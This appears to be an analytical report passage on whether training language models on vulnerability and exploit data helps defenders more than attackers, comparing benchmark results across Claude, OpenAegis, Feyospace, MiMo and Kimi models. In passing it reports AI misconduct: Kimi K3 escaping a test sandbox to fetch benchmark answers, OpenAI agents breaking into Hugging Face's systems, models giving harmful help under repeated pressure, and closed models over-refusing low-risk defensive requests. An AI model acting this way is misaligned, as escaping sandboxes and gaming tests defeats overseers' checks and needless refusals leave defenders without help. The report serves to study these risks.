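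Earlier Claude models gained their security skills as a by-product of general training. Anthropic did not want defenders to depend on incidental gains, because criminals and suspected state-backed spies were already using Claude in attacks. The announcement gives no details of the training data, which may have included proofs of concept or attack traces even though the training was for defence.

### Scores on finding and patching flaws

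Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the CTF puzzles in Cybench when it had ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved 35.9% in February 2025. With one attempt per puzzle, Sonnet 4.5 also beat the ten-attempt score of Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier. Some of the puzzles resemble defenders' work. In one, the model had to extract malware from recorded network traffic, then decompile and decrypt it. It took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

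On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can write a proof of concept for a known flaw, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time with one attempt and a $2 limit. With thirty attempts and no cost limit, it succeeded on 66.7% of the flaws. If every flaw had been equally hard, it would have reproduced nearly all of them in thirty attempts. Evidently some were easy for the model and a third were close to impossible. Thirty attempts at one flaw cost about $45, which most criminals could afford.

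Models have since passed these scores. VentureBeat reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 100% on Cybench and 83.1% on CyberGym. By July Anthropic had stopped using CyberGym because it had become too easy for the best models.

The evidence on patching is much weaker. Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to patch CyberGym flaws, given a description of each flaw and information about the crash. Claude then compared the patches with human-written ones and judged 15% of them equivalent. Claude may have graded its own work too generously, and Anthropic manually checked only a sample of the highest-scoring patches. But the comparison was also too strict, since a flaw can have several correct fixes and a good patch that differed from the human one would count as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5, when given the proof of concept, did far better in a later test by Shi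 and colleagues, which accepted any patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests. The models were different, but much of the gap could come from the grading, so the 15% is weak evidence of how well Sonnet 4.5 could patch.

Anthropic also quotes HackerOne, a company that handles reports of software flaws for other organisations. HackerOne said Sonnet 4.5 cut the time its AI agents took to process a report by 44% and improved their accuracy by 25%. These figures are closer to a measure of defensive gain than a CTF score is, but they come from a customer's endorsement, and there is no account of how HackerOne measured them.

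### How much the model could help an attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 includes tests that are closer to real attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with Anthropic on 23 private challenges that were harder than the public ones. Sonnet 4.5 was the best model so far on these challenges but solved almost none in the hardest category.

Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* concluded that the model would give "limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". The model had trouble with attacks that combined several complex steps. It sometimes listed several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them. Irregular based its conclusion about uplift on how often the model solved challenges alone, not on a comparison of attackers with and without it. The conclusion also doesn't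 cover novices.

Anthropic also had the model attack simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines to try to steal important data. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on almost every measure, and made progress on one type of network where they had all failed. On five other networks, no model stole anything. Anthropic took this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 could not yet carry out a whole attack mostly by itself.

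An attacker also needs the model to comply. Anthropic tested whether it would in Claude Code, its programming tool, with three kinds of request. Some were openly malicious, such as a request to write ransomware. Others asked for routine improvements to a file that contained malicious code, but nothing in the request indicated that the code was malicious. The rest asked for defensive work on similar files, such as a report on what a piece of malware does.

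| Request and desired result | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 with safeguards | Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious: refuses | 80.0% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Hidden malicious code: refuses | 77.0% | 52.4% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Defensive work on malware: completes | 54.3% | 87.0% | 79.3% | 91.6% |

Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was much more useful to defenders than Sonnet 4 was, and also much more likely to improve someone's malware without objecting. One possible explanation is that the new model was more willing to work on malicious files, whatever the purpose. Anthropic had also changed its safety training, so the security training may not have been the cause.

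The safeguards were extra instructions about which uses are defensive, and a reminder to check whether each file is malicious. They nearly eliminated the problem without making the model less useful to defenders. This is encouraging for a company that runs its own model, but attackers who had the model's weights could leave out the instructions.

### General progress or transfer from defensive training

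Sonnet 4.5's scores on attack-style tests rose after training meant for defence. That training may have caused some of the increase, because attackers also need to find flaws. But Anthropic credits both the security training and better general coding and reasoning, and it has not published scores for a version without the security training, so the two causes can't be separated.

Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model, by about 20 percentage points on Cybench. The security training could explain much of that lead, but Sonnet 4.5 was also better at ordinary programming and at working through long tasks with tools. To measure how much the security training improved exploit writing, Anthropic would need to train one copy of a model with the security tasks and an otherwise identical copy without them, then test both on exploit writing.

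Later models give a rough idea of how much general progress can do alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares them with each other and with Mythos 5, a stronger model from the same company:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
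|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open-source targets where the model found at least a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Exploits that ran the model's own code in Chrome's V8 engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate of finding flaws doubled and the number of Firefox exploits rose sixfold, though neither model had deliberate cyber training. General progress could therefore explain all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on Cybench, although that doesn't prove that it did. This makes Anthropic's defensive training look both less risky and less valuable, because much of the skill at attacking and at finding flaws might have arrived without it.

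Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, attributes the gap partly to the decision to avoid cyber training. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and an earlier Mythos model seems to have become good at exploits without training aimed at them.

### Where Mythos Preview's exploit skill came from

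That earlier model was Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to have its abilities to find and exploit flaws. They attributed these abilities to its general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they said made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

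The change was abrupt. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of the browser's other protections, so not all of these exploits would have worked against an ordinary user's Firefox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15.

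Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This bears directly on uplift, which benchmark scores don't measure, because the engineers probably could not have made the exploit themselves. However, they were not typical novices, and there is no count of how often they failed.

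Anthropic's account of the skill's origin is credible given what happened with Opus 5, but it is narrow. A model can learn about exploits from ordinary web text without anyone explicitly training it to write them. The account also doesn't rule out training on defensive tasks like those used for Sonnet 4.5, and some of the exploit skill could have transferred from such tasks. Anthropic's later statement about Opus 5 is stronger because it covers cyber tasks in general.

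An outside review supports the claim about exploits more firmly than the claim about finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index mostly measures exploit writing, and only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence.

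The practical gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched that code, so there may have been little left to find.

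Epoch AI thinks the main advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. It attributes the drop in false alarms partly to the model's skill with exploits, since writing an exploit is a good way to check that a suspected flaw is real. Leaving out exploit training to protect defenders may therefore also make the model less useful to them.

### Selecting tasks by who benefits

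The case for Anthropic's selection depends on what defenders and attackers need to do after finding a flaw. A defender can often fix it without writing an exploit, while an attacker usually needs one. A model that can find and patch flaws but is bad at exploiting them helps with all of the defender's work but only part of the attacker's. Opus 4.6 came close to having this mix of abilities. The case for leaving malware writing out of training is even clearer, because most defenders seldom need new malware.

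Carlini and colleagues also compare language models to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. When security researchers began using fuzzers, some people feared that attackers would gain the most. Attackers did use them, but fuzzing is now a routine part of securing open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, because defenders can use them to fix flaws before releasing code. They accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

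Finding a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic concedes in the 2025 system card that many defensive skills are similar or identical to those attackers use. An attacker who already knows how to write exploits may need only the flaw, so training a model to find flaws could give them all the help they need. Task selection offers more protection against novices, who would still have to write the exploit, but only as long as general progress doesn't teach the model to write it for them. That protection mostly disappeared between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

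The objection is stronger because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit exists, while defenders have to check the report, write a patch and get people to install it. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on. But a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them adds to defenders' workload before it makes them safer.

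The three skills Anthropic chose for Sonnet 4.5 also differ in how clearly they favour defenders. Patching does so most clearly, but it has the weakest published evidence of improvement. Testing simulated systems for weaknesses is practice at attacking them, even when the purpose is defensive. In Anthropic's announcement, CrowdStrike's chief scientist, Sven Krasser, praised Sonnet 4.5 for generating "creative attack scenarios". These scenarios help CrowdStrike study attackers, but an attacker could ask for them too.

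Anthropic has since tried to hold some of these skills back. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. According to the security blog jcmunera, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym. VentureBeat gives Opus 4.6's score as 66.6%, but Epoch AI uses a revised figure of 74%. If the revised figure is right, Opus 4.7 was no better than its predecessor at reproducing flaws despite being a better programmer, so the experiment may have worked. But it would then have held back a skill that Anthropic had improved in Sonnet 4.5 a few months earlier to help defenders.

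With Opus 5, Anthropic instead restricted how the model could be used. Its automatic filters let ordinary users search source code for flaws but block them from writing exploits or searching compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the filters can favour defenders even though both rely on the same skill. This works less well for open-source software because attackers can read that code too.

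## OpenAegis and Feyospace: training on exploits and measuring the result

Anthropic published no scores for a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its security training. Two smaller teams have since trained open-weight models on material about real flaws, including proofs of concept, and tested the models before and after training. One team also used complete exploits.

### OpenAegis

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned public records of software flaws into training tasks and used them to train a model called OpenAegis. The three kinds of task are writing a proof of concept, writing a patch, and answering questions about security.

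OpenAegis was trained from Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tested both models on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must produce a proof of concept for a known flaw, with a limit of one hour per flaw. Qwen 3.5 succeeded on 29.6% of the flaws and OpenAegis on 58.1%. OpenAegis also beat two larger general-purpose models, Kimi K2.7 (51.7%) and GLM 5.2 (43.3%). Every model had the same tools and time limit, so the gain over Qwen 3.5 probably comes from the training.

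The training also changed how the model approached tasks. Across all its attempts, OpenAegis compiled programs with a memory-checking tool 1,795 times, compared with 155 for Qwen 3.5. It was also less likely to submit one guess after another. This kind of careful checking helps attackers as much as defenders.

The team named the model after the shield of Zeus and Athena to reflect its defensive purpose. They argue that the strongest security models are closed, and that defenders need open ones whose training others can reproduce and inspect. They released the training tasks and say they released the model too, but they warn in a footnote that it carries risks and that "users should be verified on intended usage". They don't explain who would verify them, and nobody can verify the users of a model that anyone can download.

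Yang and colleagues report results only on CyberGym, which tests writing proofs of concept. The other two kinds of task, patching and question answering, are closer to defence, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these still need an equally rigorous evaluation. The published evidence for a model meant for defence is therefore a large gain in a skill that both attackers and defenders use.

### Feyospace-v1

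*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of attack data. Its training set has 164,269 step-by-step records of completed tasks, of which 28,177 are ordinary programming and the rest involve security or hardware. The security tasks come from public vulnerability records, CTF puzzles, the history of the Linux kernel, complete exploits, and the software inside devices such as routers and cameras.

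The team trained three open-weight models on this mixture. The table gives their CyberGym scores and their combined scores on three sets of CTF-style puzzles, with OpenAegis for comparison.

| Trained model | Parameters | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | CTF before | CTF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feyospace-s0 | 35 billion | 9.75% | 51.29% | 33.23% | 46.23% |
| Feyospace-s1 | 27 billion | 54.51% | 63.24% | 45.51% | 52.21% |
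| Feyospace-s2 | 122 billion | 29.07% | 50.07% | 28.31% | 40.09% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 29.6% | 58.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

The three Feyospace models gained an average of 23.76 points on CyberGym, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. The one that was already good at CyberGym gained only 8.73 points. The one that gained most, 41.54 points, started with a surprisingly low CyberGym score for a model that could solve a third of the CTF puzzles. Some of its improvement may have come from learning how to work through this type of task rather than from new knowledge about flaws.

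These gains add less to what attackers can do than a reader might infer from the percentages. In the same tests, the general-purpose open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 80.6% and 82.9% on CyberGym, so anyone able to run them already had a better model. An attacker would mainly choose the Feyospace models for their small size, since a model with 27 or 35 billion parameters needs much less hardware.

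Li and colleagues also tested whether the models would help with 500 harmful requests, including requests for malware and phishing. When each request came as a single message, the rate of harmful help fell from 14.8% to 9.4% for Feyospace-s1, but rose from 8.2% to 12.0% for s0 and to 10.0% for s2. When the tester kept pressing over several messages, the trained models gave harmful help 86.8%, 92.2% and 96.4% of the time, each more often than its starting model. Training made the models more capable, but it also made them more likely to give harmful help in five of six comparisons. The team says it prioritized helpfulness and security skill and included no separate safety training.

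Li and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the research is defensive in intent and that all work with exploits stayed inside their own isolated systems. Elsewhere they say their main motive is fairer access to advanced AI. They promise to release the training records, which would be more useful to other developers than a finished model because anyone could train a newer model on them.

Feyospace has a weaker defensive rationale than OpenAegis. It reports no scores for patching or detecting attacks, although the team built automatic checks for both repairs and exploitation into its software-flaw tasks. The team apparently had most of what it needed to measure a defensive gain.

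### How much a CyberGym gain means

In CyberGym, the patched version of a program may fix several flaws, so an input that crashes only the unpatched version may have triggered the wrong one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) audited all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). It also reviewed a full run by GLM-5.3, which had scored 85.3%. Requiring each input to trigger the intended flaw lowered the score to 78.8%.

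The exact figure is uncertain because a language model made many of those judgements, but an error of that size is too small to explain a gain of 20 or 40 points. An input that triggers a flaw other than the assigned one still demonstrates a real flaw, so it is evidence of skill.

Differences in set-up matter about as much. Li and colleagues measured 80.6% for GLM-5.3, almost five points lower than Ding and Wu did. Comparisons within one team's tests are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between teams.

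A more serious concern is that OpenAegis may have trained on some of the flaws it was tested on. CyberGym took 1,368 of its flaws from ARVO, a public collection of more than 6,100, and the rest from a related source, OSS-Fuzz. Yang and colleagues drew on both collections for their training tasks, and their account of how they built the tasks doesn't mention leaving out CyberGym's flaws.

### The experiment on exploit data

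None of the three main Feyospace models reached the two highest tiers of ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test on Chrome's V8 engine. To find out whether exploit data would help, Li and colleagues trained a fourth model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on only the 1,601 exploit tasks in their collection, some of them on V8. The model's coverage of ExploitBench's capabilities rose from 12.96% to 19.05%.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) lists the 16 capabilities in the test's five tiers:

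| Tier | Capabilities | What the model has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 2 | Reached the faulty code |
| 4 | 3 | Triggered the flaw, for example by causing a crash |
| 3 | 4 | Gained some control of memory inside the engine's protective "sandbox" |
| 2 | 5 | Read or changed memory outside the sandbox, or learned where the program keeps things |
| 1 (highest) | 2 | Taken control of what the program does next, or run its own code |

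With 41 flaws and 16 capabilities for each, there are 656 possible successes. The two percentages correspond to 85 and 125 successes, so training seems to have added about 40. Before training, the model never got beyond tier 4. Afterwards, it gained all four tier 3 capabilities on two flaws, which accounts for eight of the 40. The other 32 or so must have come from reaching and triggering flaws. Most of the gain from training on exploits was therefore in skills that defenders also use, and the model still couldn't produce a complete exploit.

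This was one experiment with one model, and the limit may not hold for larger ones. In early runs, a model of about 300 billion parameters produced complete exploits in several cases, though Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

A year earlier, experts who deliberately trained a model for attack had gained even less. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model to be as good at attacks as they could make it. Its score on professional CTF puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of OpenAI's o3. It solved none of the simulated network exercises without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of cyber risk, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

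### CyberDualEval: one flaw, three requests

CyberGym and ExploitBench use different flaws, so comparing scores on them can't show how much harder an exploit is than a proof of concept. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, made three separate requests about each of 430 flaws:

- **Analysis**: the model receives the code, without a description of the flaw, and has to find and explain a weakness.
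- **Proof of concept**: the model receives the code and a description, and has to show that the flaw is real.
- **Exploit**: the model receives the same material and has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running code or stealing private information.

The model starts afresh each time, so refusing one request doesn't affect the next. The researchers could automatically check 401 of these phases across 257 flaws: 190 analyses, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits. They compared each analysis with a hidden answer. They ran each proof of concept and exploit on vulnerable and patched versions of the software, and it had to work on the vulnerable version but not the patched one.

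Some proofs of concept are much more dangerous than others, so three security experts rated each one by how much work an attacker would still have to do. A level 1 proof of concept shows only that the flaw can be reached, and a level 2 one gives the attacker a limited effect. Level 3 provides a powerful building block for an attack. Level 4 is already an attack, or needs only a trivial change to become one, such as a different command. Pairs of experts gave identical ratings just over half the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether the rating should be in the lower two levels or the upper two. Saebo and colleagues count analysis and levels 1 and 2 as safe, and levels 3 and 4 and all exploits as risky.

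Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 low-risk proofs of concept. Of these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 analysis requests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half. The other two closed models answered some requests for proofs of concept or exploits but distinguished poorly between low-risk and high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the low-risk proofs of concept and 12.8% of the high-risk ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused the low-risk ones more often (93.0% against 75.8%). The three open-weight models hardly ever refused. Of all 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten and GLM 5.3 none.

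The main measure of these decisions is

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1

A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724. A fixed rule of answering every analysis request and refusing all others would score 0.733, so the best result came from separating the phases rather than from judging how dangerous each request was.

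Providers' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. These filters sometimes acted late, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra left behind a working proof of concept or exploit in 12 phases that ended in a refusal.

Saebo and colleagues measured success separately for safe and risky requests, counting each refusal as a failure. The open-weight models succeeded on 61.9% to 68.2% of the safe phases and 59.3% to 63.6% of the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41.4% of the risky phases and Opus 4.8 on 21.6%, while the other five closed models succeeded on none. Those five could earn credit only for analysis. Opus 5.5 did well at analysis when it answered, getting about 147 of the 190 checkable analyses right (77%).

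The checked analyses and the checked exploits cover different flaws, so the open-weight scores don't show that exploits are almost as easy as analysis. CyberGym supplied 70 of the analyses, mostly of memory errors, but none of the exploits. Of the 86 exploits, 60 came from a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, where an attack can be as short as one command. The researchers also ran each model only once.

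The refusals can hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Saebo and colleagues recount that leading closed models then refused to help with critical parts of Hugging Face's response, and the company switched to open-weight models. This incident is a better argument for a model like OpenAegis than its test scores are, although it supports having a capable open-weight model in general, not necessarily one trained on attack data.

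### Does early skill carry over to exploits?

A working proof of concept can help a model write an exploit. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept for the same flaw. The table gives the number of successes.

| Level of the proof of concept | Tasks | DeepSeek without it | DeepSeek with it | MiMo without it | MiMo with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
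| 3 | 24 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

The help also cut the amount of text the models had to process. At level 1, neither model produced an exploit for any of the nine flaws the researchers had added for this experiment, evidently because neither could work out how to turn a crash into an attack.

The model's own earlier work can help in the same way. In a smaller test on 50 flaws, GPT-5.6 Terra kept its notes from the analysis and proof-of-concept phases when it moved on to the exploit. It then averaged 5.3 turns on the exploit instead of 15.2, and its success rate on risky requests rose by six percentage points.

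These experiments show that the product of one phase helps with the next. The evidence is more mixed on whether training a model in the early phases makes it better at exploits. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents the vulnerable and patched versions of compiled programs, without the source code. The best agent identified and triggered the flaw in 88% of the tasks but exploited it in only 20%, so a model can be excellent at the early phases and still be poor at exploitation. On a subset of 20 tasks, access to the patched version raised the number of successful exploits from two (10%) to five (25%), which suggests that defenders' patches can help attackers locate flaws.

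*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two open-weight models, comes closest to a direct test of transfer. The models' security training consisted of reproducing flaws, and the report compares them with an earlier model, V2.5 Pro. In *ExploitGym*, the model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit, so the benchmark tests only the last phase.

| Test | Skill | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro |
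|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing flaws | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproducing complex flaws | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| DeepSWE | Ordinary programming | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

Exploit scores rose sharply without training on exploits. V2.6 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 17.8% on ExploitGym. That is about the same as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders six months earlier, though the set-ups may have differed.

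However, general progress could explain most of the rise, as with Claude Opus 5, rather than the security training. Security made up only 4% of the tasks in the main reinforcement-learning run and programming 68%, and the models also improved enormously at ordinary programming.

Flash and Pro have almost the same CyberGym score, but Pro wrote three times as many exploits. Both models are close to CyberGym's maximum, and Pro was clearly better on the harder reproduction test, so this result doesn't prove that reproducing flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. CyberGym has become too easy for its scores to predict exploit skill, and a developer who relied on it to judge a model's danger would have missed the difference between these two.

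Transfer can be uneven even between types of exploit. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model raised its average score from 6.58 to 9.38 on flaws that let an attacker run code, but did not improve its score on flaws that expose files outside the intended folder. Lee and Brumley likewise found that for publicly available models, the type of flaw was the main predictor of how far they got.

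Skill at the early steps of an attack helps a model write exploits most when little work remains after the proof of concept, as with many flaws in web software. For these flaws, a developer who trains on proofs of concept but leaves out exploits gets very little protection. The same choice gives some protection for memory errors in a well-protected program such as Chrome, because the remaining steps are hard enough that training on proofs of concept has not been sufficient for small and medium-sized models.

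### The comparison nobody has published

None of these projects measured both defence and offence before and after the same training.

| Source | Compared models before and after training | Attack skills tested | Defensive skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Proofs of concept | None |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Proofs of concept, CTF, exploits | None |
| Wallace and colleagues | Yes | CTF, simulated networks | None |
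| *MiMo-V2.6* | Between versions | Proofs of concept, exploits | None |
| Saebo and colleagues | No | Proofs of concept, exploits | Analysis |
| *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) | No | Breaking in | Detecting and patching flaws |

Even if proofs of concept counted on both sides, the first four rows would lack any test of patching or of detecting attacks.

The last study comes closest to a fair contest because it ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, as attacker and defender in live competitions. The defender patched flaws 54.3% of the time, while the attacker got in 28.3% of the time. This lead did not hold up when the defender also had to keep the service running and stop the attack completely. Measuring patching without these conditions could therefore overstate a defensive gain.

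The gap exists partly because research on security agents concentrates on finding and exploiting flaws. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that offensive uses had advanced faster than many defensive ones, and that much of the defensive work remained in simulations or used controlled alerts. Success is also easier to check for an attack, where a program either crashes or doesn't, than for a patch, which has to remove the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else.

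The missing comparison would give four copies of one model the same amount of training on different data. The first would train only on patching and detection. The second would also train on proofs of concept, and the third on both proofs of concept and exploits. The fourth would train on ordinary programming, to show how much of any change comes from better general programming ability. All four copies and the original model would then take the same tests of detection, patching and exploit writing.

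The programming copy is a necessary control because the effect of programming training on attack skill is hard to predict. Li and colleagues point to two models that other developers had trained, mainly for programming, from the same starting model. The starting model scored 19.68% on a set of CTF puzzles, while one of the trained models scored 4.79% and the other 23.40%. Without such a control, researchers could easily attribute a change in attack skill to the wrong data.

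The comparison between the second and third copies matters most to a developer choosing training data, because it would show what the exploits add. If they noticeably improved patching or detection, the developer would have to weigh that gain against the added help to attackers. If they improved only exploit writing, the developer could leave them out without making the model less useful to defenders. To estimate uplift from the change in attack scores, the researchers would also have to compare the results with what attackers can already do using models such as MiMo-V2.6 Pro.

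A rougher version would need no new training. Someone with access to OpenAegis could run it and Qwen 3.5 on CyberGym-E2E, which scores patches, and on *ExploitGym*, which scores exploits. Comparing their scores would show whether OpenAegis's training helped defenders more than attackers, though it would not separate the effects of the three kinds of training task.

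## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing cyberattack data before an open release

Few developers have compared two copies of a large model that differ mainly in whether their later training included attack data. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, did so in October 2026, when it was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and would no longer be able to control who used them. It removed security material from the model's training and compared the result with a version that had kept the material. The comparison covers only exploit writing, so evidence about the effect on defenders has to come from other tests.

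### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The practice covered hundreds of subject areas.

Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot added post-training. Moonshot had not set out to train an attacker. It traced the improvement to security material scattered through the mid-training data and a set of security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. Mid-training is a stage between the first training on general text and post-training. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both mid-training and reinforcement learning and kept the general programming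 tasks.

This is a form of data filtering, applied only after K3 had been trained. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so it probably kept what K3 had learned about exploits. The comparison therefore shows the effect of withholding further attack data from a model that has already learned from some. A model that had never seen any might behave differently.

### The exploit test

Moonshot's in-house test asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of K3, both versions of K3.1 Pro, and a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

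| Model | Solved | Failed | Equivalent score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |

The removal cost 9.5 points. Since the unfiltered version failed so few tasks, that was enough to double the failure rate. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points on K3, and the released model kept most of the gain:

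(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

The 83% may somewhat understate the gap between the released model and the unfiltered version, because the unfiltered version had nearly completed the test and any further lead couldn't be measured. The odds of success (tasks solved per task failed) are less affected by this. Removing the data cut them by more than half, from 9.5 to 4.3. K3's odds were only 0.5, however, so the released model is still proportionally much closer to the unfiltered version than to K3.

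A bigger problem is that the test in the table's last column may have had only 21 tasks, the smallest number that fits all four percentages. In that case, the unfiltered model solved only two more tasks than the released one. If two equally skilled models got different results on just two tasks, the unfiltered one would solve both a quarter of the time by chance. The removal could easily have had no effect, or twice the effect Moonshot measured. Even if the true loss were four tasks, the released model would have kept eight of the 12 tasks gained since K3. The evidence that most of the skill survived is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the removal reduced it.

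### Where the remaining skill came from

General programming skill is the most likely explanation for most of what remained. Someone writing an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, run it, work out why an attempt failed and try again, and programming tasks train all of that. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether coding agents can complete realistic tasks at the command line, while K3 scored 13%. Claude Opus 5 and Xiaomi's MiMo models also became much better at exploits as they improved at programming, without training aimed at exploits.

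The 83% is the share of the gain that the model could make without the security material, but it doesn't measure how much of the skill came from programming. A third version, trained on the security material but without the extra programming, might also have kept a large share of the gain, because either kind of training could teach some of the same skills. Moonshot has not published such a comparison.

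The filter may also have missed some attack data. Ordinary code is full of bug reports, crash fixes and tests of input checks, and a developer who wants to keep general programming data has to decide which of these count as security material. A strict filter would remove useful programming examples, but a loose one would leave in many that teach a model how software fails. The extra post-training may also have helped the model use knowledge from K3's original training that K3 itself could rarely use.

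One private test can't separate these explanations. Someone may also have already published exploits for the disclosed flaws in its tasks, and a model with internet access could look them up. Constantin mentions that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. A larger set of tasks that other researchers could inspect and rerun would settle much of this, particularly if Moonshot also let them test the unfiltered version.

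### Kimi K3 as the starting point

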